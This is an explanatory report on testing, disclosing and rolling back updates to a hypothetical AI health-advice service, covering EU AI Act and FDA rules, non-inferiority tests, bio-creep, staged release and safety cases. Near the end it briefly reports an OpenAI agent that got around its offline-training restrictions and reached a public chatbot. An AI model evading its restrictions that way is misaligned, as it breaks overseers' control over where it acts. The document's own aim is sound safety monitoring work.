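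A version's accuracy is hard to measure when the correct answers arrive late. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that its maker, GRAIL, was checking against the diagnoses doctors made over the following 30 months. If GRAIL updated the test monthly, it would release 30 more versions before it had the full results for the first. A developer in this position has to rely on earlier signs, such as how many patients the new version classifies differently.

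Tests of an updated system can also miss harm that the update causes in another system. In a hospital example from CERRE, one vendor's system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's system uses this score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update within the first system's approved plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the scores now mean something slightly different, the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The hospital would need to retest the alarm system whenever its inputs change.

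A trigger based on use covers a system that moves into more dangerous work without any technical change. But this move may happen without anyone deciding to make it. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Human resources staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates. Similarly, a clinic's receptionists might start asking the health-advice service which patients to see first. The developer would notice only if it studied how people used the service.

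Regular reviews can catch outdated advice, new uses and accumulated small updates because they happen whether or not anyone notices a change. On their own, though, they are slow, and a version with a rate of 5.0 released just after a quarterly review could cause about 1,000 extra harmful answers before the next one.

A supplier's unannounced update doesn't set off most of these triggers, because the developer doesn't know the size of the change, and neither the intended use nor the developer's own code has changed. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies in a supply chain should notify each other about modifications. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help needed for compliance. The health-advice developer could use that agreement to require a named model version and notice before any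 change.

The developer should also put the same questions to the live service every day. Seriously harmful answers are too rare for a small set of questions to reveal a modest rise, but a change in the recommended action, such as "see a doctor" becoming "rest at home", is easier to spot. The model may answer the same question differently each time, so the developer would first need to know how much the answers vary when the service hasn't changed.

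### When users can't tell why the answer changed

An update can pass every safety check and still confuse the people who rely on the system. Hatherley calls one form of this problem "update opacity", where expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor might enter one patient's symptoms and get a diagnosis, then enter identical symptoms for a second patient after an update and get a different one. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor now has to reconcile both diagnoses with her own opinion.

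The same thing can happen between places. If two hospitals retrain copies of a system on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different answers to the same question on the same day.

Hatherley cites a 2019 experimental study in which updates to an AI system disrupted people's understanding of when to trust it, and the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply. Performance recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. If a service is updated monthly, the next update might arrive before they have finished learning.

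Stopping updates wouldn't solve the problem, because the world changes too. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to seek help for a rare disease, and a model trained on earlier patients becomes less accurate. He considers three remedies and finds limits or risks in each. Developers could explain the old and new outputs side by side, report on the model throughout its life, or design updates to stay compatible with what users have learned. The last can conflict with accuracy, because the new version may have to keep old behaviour that a better model would change.

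### Levels and disclosure thresholds

Telling users about every update would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose separate tests for whether a system may stay in use and whether its users need to hear about a change. The developer first chooses several measures of how well the system works, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. Let $\mathbf{m}(t)$ be the list of results at time $t$. A function $L$ sorts these results into a small number of trustworthiness levels:

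$$T(t) = L(\mathbf{m}(t))$$

In the simplest illustration, accuracy is the only measure, and the levels change at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system in the top level, but a fall below 0.9 moves it down a level and leads to further action, which might be a correction, a rollback or a new conformity assessment. Using levels instead of a continuous score avoids reopening the assessment after every small fluctuation, though a system close to a boundary could still cross it by chance.

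The second test applies to updates that stay within a level. Let $t_0$ be the time of deployment, $t_i$ the time of a later update and $\Delta$ a measure of how far apart two sets of results are. The developer tells users about the update if

$$\Delta(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold that depends on the setting. One simple choice for $\Delta$ is to add up the absolute differences between the results. Because the comparison is always with the system as first deployed, small changes in the same direction accumulate until they cross the threshold.

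The paper's medical example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or keep monitoring. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays in the top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms and reverses its advice in some borderline cases.

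Under the framework, doctors would be told in a short banner that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. They could tap it for a comparison, and auditors would get a fuller record. Ferrario and Hatherley also imagine a doctor who, unaware of an update four days earlier, sends a patient to monitoring. If the patient gets worse, the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. A record of the disclosure would show whether anyone had told the doctor about the update.

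The example is invented, and Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the framework. They leave it to future researchers to study how different kinds of disclosure affect people's use of a system. A doctor with minutes to treat a stroke might ignore the banner, or read it and distrust good advice.

The result also depends heavily on what the developer measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy barely moves, so the update would cross the threshold only if the list of measures included something like transfer recommendations by age. In the earlier example of an update that swaps the health-advice service's strengths and weaknesses, suppose the rate of harmful answers falls from 3.0 to 0.5 per 1,000 for drug interactions and rises from 0.5 to 3.0 for rashes, and people ask about the two equally often. The two versions are then 5.0 apart when measured by topic but 0 apart when measured by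 overall rate.

The fixed baseline causes a different problem. If the developer sets $\epsilon$ at 1.5 and makes the same change in five equal steps, the second step correctly crosses the threshold. After that, however, every minor update triggers another notice because the service is still far from the original. If the developer restores the original version a year later, the distance falls to 0 and users get no notice, even though the service's strengths and weaknesses have just reversed.

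It would be better to measure the distance from the version users last heard about. The developer would then announce the second and fourth steps and the return to the original version. But the safety limit should keep its fixed baseline, because telling people that a service has become worse doesn't make it safer.

### Five updates to the health-advice service

The table below sorts five updates, assuming that the health-advice service is a high-risk medical device under EU law and that the FDA regulates it in the United States. The EU verdicts are only likely, because the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

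| Update | Substantial under the AI Act? | Could an FDA plan cover it? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly refresh of treatment guidelines | No, if the first assessment planned for it and the results stay within its limits | Yes, if the plan describes it | Routine tests, plus a check of the changed advice |
| Deleting the line about checking doses with a pharmacist | Probably, if it weakens a control that the first assessment relied on | Only if the developer had justified it in advance | New judgement on all advice about doses |
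| Letting the service order repeat medicines | Yes, because it changes the intended purpose | No, if it changes the intended use | Full assessment before release |
| Supplier replaces the model without notice | Probably, if it affects compliance | No, because the developer never tested the change | Return to the old model if possible, then assess the new one fully |
| Nurse reads one answer in fifty instead of one in ten | Possibly, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements | Not if the plan relies on her checks | New judgement on how quickly staff would notice a fault |

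Only the guideline refresh can go ahead on routine tests alone, and even then a new guideline may change the advice enough that the developer should tell regular users. Before deleting the line that tells users to check the dose with a pharmacist, the developer needs to find out how many people act on a wrong dose without that reminder.

The nurse's change doesn't alter any answers, so a test of the service's output would miss it. But the change makes a bad update much more likely to go unnoticed for days. If a clinic makes the change to save her time, the developer may not hear about it unless their contract requires the clinic to report it.

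## Setting limits for one update and for a long series

Once a developer decides that an update needs a fresh judgement, it has to choose how much worse the new version may be and how sure it must be, before release, that the version is within that limit. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take may be worth approving even if it is slightly less effective than the old one. Their methods work well for a single comparison but need changes when each approved version becomes the standard for judging the next.

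### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new version is worse than its comparator by less than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains for machine-learning models, the starting assumption is that the new version is worse by more than the margin, and the evidence has to overturn that assumption. In an ordinary significance test, the starting assumption is that there is no difference.

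Let $\hat{d}$ be the measured rise in the rate of harmful answers, $s$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the new version passes if

$$\hat{d} + 1.645\,s < m$$

A version that is worse by exactly the margin then has about a 5% chance of passing. Releasing the update unless the tests find a statistically significant worsening would reverse the burden of proof, because an update would be more likely to pass if the developer tested it less.

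Suppose the reference version of the health-advice service gives 1.0 harmful answers per 1,000, a new version gives 1.5, and the margin is 0.5. If testers mark 20,000 answers from each version, a developer who releases updates unless the test finds a significant worsening would release the new version about 60% of the time. With 5,000 answers from each, the developer would release it more than 80% of the time. The non-inferiority test would pass it about 5% of the time at either sample size.

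The difference grows when a developer checks many groups of users. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that harmed one group out of 32. Releasing unless harm was detected let the update through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. The first rule did so badly partly because it corrected for making 32 comparisons, which is meant to prevent false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect.

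### Bio-creep

Suppose the developer sets the margin at 5% of the previous version's rate, and every monthly update raises the rate by the full 5%. After $n$ updates the rate is $1.05^n$ per 1,000. It first exceeds the hard limit of 1.5 at the ninth update, when it reaches 1.55, and it is 1.80 after the twelfth.

This is bio-creep, and even perfectly accurate tests would approve all twelve updates. The yearly allowance of 500 extra harmful answers wouldn't stop it in the first year either, because the twelve versions together cause only about 393.

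The earlier figure of a 46% chance of at least one wrong approval, from twelve bad updates tested at a 5% error rate, assumes that the tests are independent. If they are not, the chance could be as high as 60%. To keep it below 5% for the year however the tests are related, the developer could run each test at an error rate of about 0.4%. This does not address bio-creep, which depends on the choice of comparator.

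### Choosing which earlier versions to compare with

Feng and colleagues studied both problems for medical software. They describe the permitted changes as an acceptability graph, in which each version is a point and an arrow from one version to another means that the update is acceptable. Let $m_k(f)$ be the score of version $f$ on measure $k$, where higher is better, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the margin for that measure. There is an arrow from $f$ to $f'$ if

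$$m_k(f') \geq m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

The new version must therefore be nearly as good on every measure and better on at least one. This rules out pointless changes, but it would also block a cheaper model that was exactly as safe and accurate as the old one, unless cost was one of the measures.

An arrow from the first version to the second and another from the second to the third don't guarantee an arrow from the first to the third. Suppose the measures are sensitivity, the share of ill people that a test identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people that it clears. With a margin of 5 percentage points, one update might lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25. The next might raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable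 compared with the version before it, but together they leave both measures 1.25 points lower than at the start, so there is no arrow from the first version to the third.

The developer could compare each new version with the first one, the latest one, or every version approved so far. Comparing only with the latest allows bio-creep, in which small declines add up over many updates. Comparing only with the first prevents this, but after a run of improvements it would let the system fall back to slightly below its original performance. Requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with all approved versions prevents both problems.

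Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Their bad approval count is the expected number of such approvals within a window of recent updates. To control it, they treat the error rate as an allowance. Each new proposal spends part of it, $\alpha_t$, and the amounts spent within the window must satisfy

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_t \leq \alpha$$

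The share of the error allowance used by each test becomes available again when that test leaves the window. With a total allowance of 0.2 and a window of 15 updates, dividing the allowance evenly gives each proposal an error rate of a little over 1%. A developer that updates monthly would then make at most about one bad approval every six years on average. A window that never ended would give stronger protection, but eventually almost none of the allowance would be left and hardly any updates could be approved.

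Comparing a proposal with many earlier versions doesn't use up extra allowance. The policy compares the proposal with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can get through only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so every comparison can use the proposal's full error rate.

A second policy also restores allowance whenever an approved version is shown to be better than the current benchmark. That version then becomes the new benchmark. Feng and colleagues chose not to restore allowance for every approval, because a developer could then earn it by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable replacements for the other.

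### What the simulations showed

Feng and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on several imaginary developers, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The two policies with error allowances used a level of 0.2 and a window of 15. The comparisons with only the first or latest version used an error rate of 5% per test. The table gives sensitivity in percent. The results for specificity were mostly similar.

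| Policy | Slowly worsening proposals: final version | Proposals that improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final version | Retraining on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
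| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all, with an error allowance | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| The same, with rewards for benchmarks | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

The first developer alternated between the two kinds of trade-off described above. The policy that compared each update with the latest version approved about nine of this developer's updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about 7 points. The policies with error allowances approved about one update each, with a loss of roughly a point.

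The second developer's proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing each proposal with the first version did badly, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a single window, because almost anything looked acceptable next to a weak original. Comparing with the latest version did slightly better than the stricter policies, so it doesn't always lead to bio-creep, but it is dangerous when there is a long run of small declines.

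The last two columns show the drawbacks of strict policies when updates are good. When the developer retrained on more data, the policy that compared each update with all versions approved only about two updates, while the policy that approved everything let through about 38. The stricter policy's final version was nearly as good, with a sensitivity of 95.2% against 95.8%, but patients waited longer for the improvement. When improvements were large, the strict policies averaged about 2 points lower than the latest-version rule. The paper's text gives a 4% gap between the final versions in that case, but its table shows almost no difference.

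These results support comparing each update with more than just the latest version, but the exact figures depend on developers that Feng and colleagues invented. A real developer might propose mostly harmless changes, and the strict policies would then mainly cause delay.

### When the population changes

The guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay the same over time. Feng and colleagues found that their policies still worked when conditions changed, as long as the same updates remained acceptable. When the ranking of versions kept changing, a bad update could look good while it was being tested. In that simulation, the policy with an error allowance ended at a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

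Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, allowed conditions to change by a limited amount each period. Her method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to using no model at all, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. If $L_j$ is the latest loss of strategy $j$, its weight changes according to

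$$w_j^{\text{new}} \propto w_j\, e^{-\lambda L_j}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the method learns. At $\lambda = 1.6$, about the average in Feng's simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's loses about 27% of its weight relative to the other each period.

The system can also abstain from predicting, for a fixed penalty. The health-advice service, for example, could abstain by passing a question to a nurse. Feng proves that the average risk stays below this penalty plus a margin. The guarantee can't replace a hard limit, because it covers only the average and so allows individual bad versions, and because the margin was as large as 60% of the penalty in her simulations.

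Feng also tried the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. A model for predicting deaths in hospital got worse when left unchanged, with its loss rising from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every retrained version gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method averaged about 0.08. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which showed a clearer change over time, the method did almost as well as the best fixed strategy. Its main attraction is that nobody has to know in advance which strategy will be best. However, it needs correct answers for a fresh sample every period, and a health-advice service might wait months for those.

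### Testing on the same questions again

Good test questions are expensive, so developers reuse them. Developers learn something about the test from each result, and later versions can score higher without being better. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately exploited this by making 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible. In 75% of runs, at least one inferior change passed tests set at an error rate of 10%. By the end, the test results indicated that the model had improved, although its accuracy had fallen.

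Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. Over twelve updates, the different sequences of pass-or-fail results can still lead to 4,095 possible tests, and dividing a 5% error rate equally among them would leave about 0.001% for each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead reassign an approved update's share of the error rate to later updates. In a simulation with 15 tests of mostly good updates, this raised the average number of approvals from 2 to 4.5, and two further refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5.

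AI systems that revise themselves make the problem worse because they can propose hundreds of changes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds and tested them all on the same data. With the most error-prone existing method they tried, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own method accepted no such changes in 30 runs at either of two test sizes. It tells the system only whether a change was accepted, and it divides its error rate among all the paths the search could take.

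This method compares each change with the current version, but it avoids the usual risk of bio-creep because each change must be shown to be an improvement, leaving no margin within which small losses could accumulate. The mistaken acceptances did little lasting damage in this experiment. With 2,000 test examples, picking the best-scoring change ended 7.04 percentage points above the starting version, and the new method ended 7.02 points above. A strict rule matters more for rare, serious harms, which a later improvement in average accuracy might not undo.

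Other methods spread a fixed error rate over an unlimited number of updates. In their work on AI agents that run statistical tests, Sun and colleagues give update $r$ a share proportional to $1/r^2$. With a lifetime total of 5%, the first update would get about 3%, the second 0.8% and the twelfth 0.02%. The health-advice developer would then need about three times as many answers for the twelfth test as for a test at 5%. Sun and colleagues can use such strict tests because they can simulate as much data as they need. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) also requires every self-modification to pass a gate with a fixed error budget.

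### How many answers a test needs

Rare harms require very large tests. Suppose the new version and its reference both have a harm rate $p$, and the developer marks $n$ separate answers from each. To have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a one-sided error rate of 5%, it needs approximately

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

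| Margin, per 1,000 | Answers from each version | Time for the service to give that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (5% of the rate) | 4.9 million | Almost 5 years |
| 0.2 | 309,000 | Almost 4 months |
| 0.5 | 49,000 | 18 days |

The 5% margin that looked cautious in the bio-creep example is therefore impossible to check for a monthly update. Lowering each test's error rate to 0.4%, so that twelve tests a year have a combined error rate of 5%, would roughly double every figure. If a nurse spends two minutes marking each answer, 49,000 answers take more than 1,600 hours.

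A margin has to be small enough that the harm it permits is acceptable and large enough for a test to detect. If no margin meets both conditions, the developer should admit that it can't verify the update this way. It might instead release less often, limit what the system does, or rely on a design that makes the harm impossible. If the developer chose a wide margin only because the test is small, its testing budget would determine how much harm is acceptable.

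### Paired tests, proxies and severity weights

A test needs fewer questions when both versions are given the same ones, because the two will often fail on the same questions. Only questions on which exactly one version gives a harmful answer affect the result, and their share, $q$, replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. If the two versions share 80% of their harmful answers, $q$ is 0.4 per 1,000, and a test with a margin of 0.05 needs about 990,000 questions instead of 4.9 million. A margin of 0.5 needs about 9,900, or somewhat more in practice, because a test that small would include only about four questions on which exactly one version fails.

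The saving disappears if the versions fail on different questions. Language models make this more likely because they may answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old version's answers and reusing them in the comparison, since even an unchanged model can appear different when it answers again.

A proxy is an event that tends to accompany the harm but is more common. If 20 answers in every 1,000 contain some dosing error, most of them minor, the developer would need about 242,000 answers from each version to rule out a 5% rise in dosing errors, a twentieth of the number needed for serious harm. But an update can change how often dosing errors lead to serious harm, as deleting the line about checking doses with a pharmacist might. The developer can use the proxy to detect problems early, but shouldn't approve an update on the proxy alone.

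Weighting harmful answers by severity makes measurement harder. Suppose 1 in 100 harmful answers causes a permanent injury, and the developer counts each of those as 100 ordinary ones. These rare cases then make up about half of the weighted total, so the developer would need about 126 million answers from each version to rule out a 5% rise. Weighting also lets a fall in minor harms offset a rise in permanent injuries, which the separate limit for irreversible harms prevents.

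### New errors behind an unchanged average

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. If both versions of the health-advice service have a rate of 1.0 and share 80% of their harmful answers, the update creates about 200 new harmful answers a year and removes as many. If they share none, it creates and removes 1,000, but the average rate is still 1.0.

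Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran the 2019 experiment on updates and users' trust that Hatherley cites. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This percentage barely changes when harms are rare. With 200 new harmful answers a year, 99.98% of the previously safe answers stay safe, and with 1,000, 99.9% do. A count of new harmful answers shows this fivefold increase much more clearly.

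Negative flips also occur in language models. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2024 study, *MUSCLE*, documented them when developers replaced a base model and the small add-ons that adapt it to particular tasks. Sun and colleagues found that different models often choose different ways to analyse the same data, even when given the same options. This suggests that replacing a model could change many individual answers without changing the average much, though it doesn't show how often the changes are harmful.

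The usual tests don't prevent flips. The test in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* compares the number of tasks that only the new version gets right with the number that only the old version gets right. At an ordinary error rate, a change that fixed 100 failures and caused 60 new ones would pass easily. That may be a good trade for a classifier, but in health advice the 60 new failures could affect answers that regular users have learned to trust.

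A limit on the number of new harmful answers would be better than a ban, which would block a version that removed 900 harmful answers a year and introduced 100. The rule would also have a nurse read each new harmful answer before release. If most of them concern one topic, the developer may be able to fix that topic or warn the users it affects.

### Limits for groups of users

Setting separate limits for different groups requires more tests for each update. Zhang and colleagues show that the developer doesn't have to divide its error rate among the groups if an update must pass for all of them. The developer would release a harmful update only if the test for the harmed group were wrong, and the chance of that is no higher than that test's error rate. The developer does need to divide the error rate when it tests several candidate versions and may release any that pass. In a simulation with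 100 harmful candidates, the developer released a harmful version in 97.5% of trials without correcting for this, and in 3.0% with the correction.

Good updates fail more often when there are many groups. If an update has an 80% chance of passing for each of eight groups, and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all eight is only 17%. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with a small model that reads handwritten digits. Further training on all ten digits raised its average accuracy over five runs, but they had only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit, and no update passed. The old model stayed in use every time, which was safe but meant losing a real improvement.

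### A filled-in specification

The combined rule for the health-advice service set a hard limit, a band for the three-month average and a yearly allowance. The specification below adds a test for each update and a rule for changing the reference. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | No version above 1.5 seriously harmful answers per 1,000 |
| Reference version | The version at release, with a rate of 1.0 |
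| Test questions | The previous month's questions, about 83,000, put to both versions |
| Margin | The new version must be less than 0.4 per 1,000 worse than the reference |
| Error rate | 0.4% per test, for up to twelve tests a year, including failed attempts |
| New harmful answers | No more than 40 on the month's questions, and a nurse reads each one |
| Permanent injury | The developer fixes any new answer that could cause one before release |
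| Groups | Less than 1.0 per 1,000 worse for children, tested on three months of questions, and for people asking about insulin, tested on a year of questions |
| Yearly allowance | 500 extra harmful answers |

The margin is wider than the 0.2 allowed for the three-month average because one month's questions can't support a stricter test. It still keeps an approved version below 1.4, which leaves some room under the hard limit. If every version used the full margin all year, the service would give 400 extra harmful answers, leaving 100 of the allowance for faults that staff discover after release. But the band for the three-month average should stop the developer from using the full margin for that long.

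The next table gives the approximate chance of passing the main test, assuming that 0.8 harmful answers per 1,000 are common to both versions.

| True rate of the new version | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 24% |
| 1.3 | 4% |
| 1.4 | 0.4% |

If each proposed version were 5% worse than the one before, the chance that the first four all pass would be about 5%. The test therefore stops bio-creep much earlier than the hard limit would. It also rejects most versions with a rate of 1.2, some of which might have benefits that justify the extra risk. A developer that wants to release one of those should make that case openly instead of widening the margin.

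The group limits are looser because the groups are small. People asking about insulin send only about 20,000 questions a year, which is just enough to rule out a doubling of the group's rate. The group tests also reuse some questions from one month to the next, so the engineers should learn only whether an update passed. This restriction conflicts with sending a nurse's findings back for repair. One solution is to remove from later tests any question the engineers have seen.

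Marking 83,000 answers by hand every month would be impractical. An automated marker could flag 1% of them, and a nurse could read those 830 in about 28 hours at two minutes each. The specification would then depend on the marker catching nearly all seriously harmful answers from both versions, so staff would need to check samples of the unflagged answers. If the developer changed the marker in the same month as the model, the two versions' results would no longer be comparable.

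The reference also has to change eventually. As versions move further from the original, they will share fewer of its errors. If they shared none, an update that was exactly as safe as the reference would pass only about 38% of the time. The supplier may also withdraw the old model. The developer could follow four rules:

1. A version can become the new reference if a test without any margin shows that it is safer than the current one. This resembles the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues use, and it makes the standard stricter over time.
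2. If the old reference is no longer usable, the developer picks an approved version and subtracts any shortfall from the margin. If the replacement could be up to 0.1 worse than the old reference, later versions get a margin of 0.3.
3. If medical guidance changes, staff mark both versions again under the new guidance, and the hard limit stays at 1.5.
4. Nobody changes the reference while an update is waiting for approval, and someone who doesn't profit from releases approves the change.

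A reset must not give the developer a fresh error allowance, because the developer could then reset whenever the allowance ran out. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language model rankings. When the test questions change, its method starts collecting evidence from zero again and gives each edition of the test only a share of the total error rate. The health-advice developer could likewise set aside part of its 5% for use after resets.

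The first rule gives the developer a reason not to report a very good version, because later versions would have to match it. An annual review that checks every approved version would help. The reviewers should retest the best one on new questions, since the lowest of twelve measured rates is probably due in part to luck.

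## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing updates

Some bad updates will pass their tests. The harm they cause then depends on how many people the developer exposes to them at first, how soon staff notice, and whether staff can still undo the change.

### Trials that users don't see

The developer can first run a shadow trial, in which the old and new versions both answer every live question but users see only the old version's answers. The trial uses current questions and the live service's databases and filters, so it can reveal faults that a test on last month's questions would miss, such as a broken link to the pharmacy database. It roughly doubles the computing cost but doesn't put users at risk.

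A shadow trial can't show how people would respond. A nurse can see that the new version tells a parent to wait until morning, but not whether the parent would have waited. If the health-advice service could order repeat medicines, the developer would also have to block the new version's orders and simulate what happened next. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. The overview also reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

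### Releasing to a few users first

The next step is to send the new version a small share of the traffic. At 5%, the bad update from the earlier example, which gives 5.0 harmful answers per 1,000, causes about 0.5 extra harmful answers a day instead of 11. But staff also collect evidence twenty times more slowly. If they need three days of full traffic to notice the fault, they need sixty days at 5%, and the update causes about 33 extra harmful answers either way.

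Staged release helps mainly because staff can check a larger share of the new version's answers. A nurse who can read 274 answers a day reads one in ten after a full release, but at 5% of traffic she has time to read all 137 answers that the new version gives each day. Suppose staff withdraw the update when she finds a third seriously harmful answer. With a full release, this takes about 2.2 days on average, and the update causes 24 extra harmful answers in that time. At 5%, it takes about 4.4 days and causes 2.4. If staff then need another day to act, that day adds 11 extra harmful answers with a full release and 0.5 at 5%.

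This works for large faults. But if the update raised the rate only from 1.0 to 1.4, the nurse would need about six months at 5% of traffic to notice, even if she read every answer. Small groups are also hard to check. People asking about insulin, for example, would send the new version only about 19 questions a week. The developer therefore still needs the large tests before release.

The new version should also go first to a random 5% of users, who are the best guide to how it will affect everyone else. Each user should stay on one version so that the advice they get doesn't change from one question to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages for a different reason, to limit who could misuse it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", while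 a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. But selected organisations aren't typical users, so their experience is a poor guide to, for example, how the model answers a worried parent.

A slow release also delays repairs. Suppose new medical guidance has raised the old version's rate to 2.0, and an update brings it back to 1.0. If the developer gives the update 5% of traffic for one week and 25% for the next, users of the old version get about 33 harmful answers that an immediate release would have prevented. That is as much harm as the bad update causes in three days. An urgent repair needs a faster route, preferably one that changes only answers on the affected topic.

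### Deciding when to stop

The developer should write the stopping rule before the release, because people who have already seen a bad result may try to explain it away. The table shows the chance that the developer stops a release in its first week at 5% of traffic, depending on how many seriously harmful answers the nurse must find to trigger a stop.

| Harmful answers needed to stop | True rate of 1.0 | True rate of 1.5 | True rate of 5.0 |
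|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 18% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 71% |

Stopping at three seems a reasonable compromise. Over twelve good updates, the developer would have about a 60% chance of at least one false stop, which would cause some delay. A bad update that got through the first week would probably fail soon after moving to 25% of traffic. But no stopping rule in the table reliably catches a version at the hard limit of 1.5. The developer could add a rule to stop the release immediately after a single answer likely to cause death or permanent injury.

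The rule should let staff end the trial early because of harm, but not because the results look good. At a rate of 5.0, there is about a 13% chance that the first three days at 5% of traffic will include no harmful answers. A developer who moved to a full release after three days without harmful answers would therefore release this version to everyone about one time in eight.

Someone on duty must also be able to act on an alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to work offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An automatic stop could have prevented most of those two and a half hours, whereas a faster alarm would have saved at most 15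 minutes. Automatic stops are harder to justify for a service that people depend on, because a false alarm could leave patients without advice. The health-advice service could instead switch automatically to the old version.

### Keeping the safety case valid

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers traditionally finished it before a system went into use and revised it after major changes. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers keep checking the argument's assumptions and revise the argument when an assumption fails.

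UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, connects such arguments to measurements through safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The claim that a car rarely passes too close to cyclists could have an indicator that measures close passes per million miles. If the rate exceeds the threshold, engineers have to reconsider the claim, even if the car has never hit anyone.

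*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies these ideas to AI in what it calls the continuous-evolution pattern. The main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support it:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for changing the system and for rolling changes back.
- The new version performs no worse than the previous version, or an alternative system, on safety tests.
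- Indicators from live use stay within bounds that the developer declared beforehand.

The evidence includes test reports, trends in incidents and records of who approved the release. Each item has a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, so a reviewer can tell which version it describes. For the health-advice service, the claims and indicators might look like this:

| Claim | Indicator | Alert threshold | Response |
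|---|---|---|---|
| The new version has no large fault | Harmful answers found in the first week at 5% of traffic | 3 | Withdraw the update |
| Staff can withdraw an update within three days | Time taken in the latest rehearsal | More than 3 days | Release nothing until a rehearsal succeeds |
| Nurses check enough answers | Share of answers they read | Below 1 in 10 | Restore the checks before the next release |
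| The automated marker finds serious errors | Planted errors that it misses | More than 1 in 100 | Have nurses recheck its recent results |
| The supplier hasn't changed the model | Daily test questions on which the recommended action changes | More than usual | Treat the model as a new version |

Only the first and last indicators measure the service's answers. The others measure staff's ability to notice and correct a fault, which can decline while the answers stay the same.

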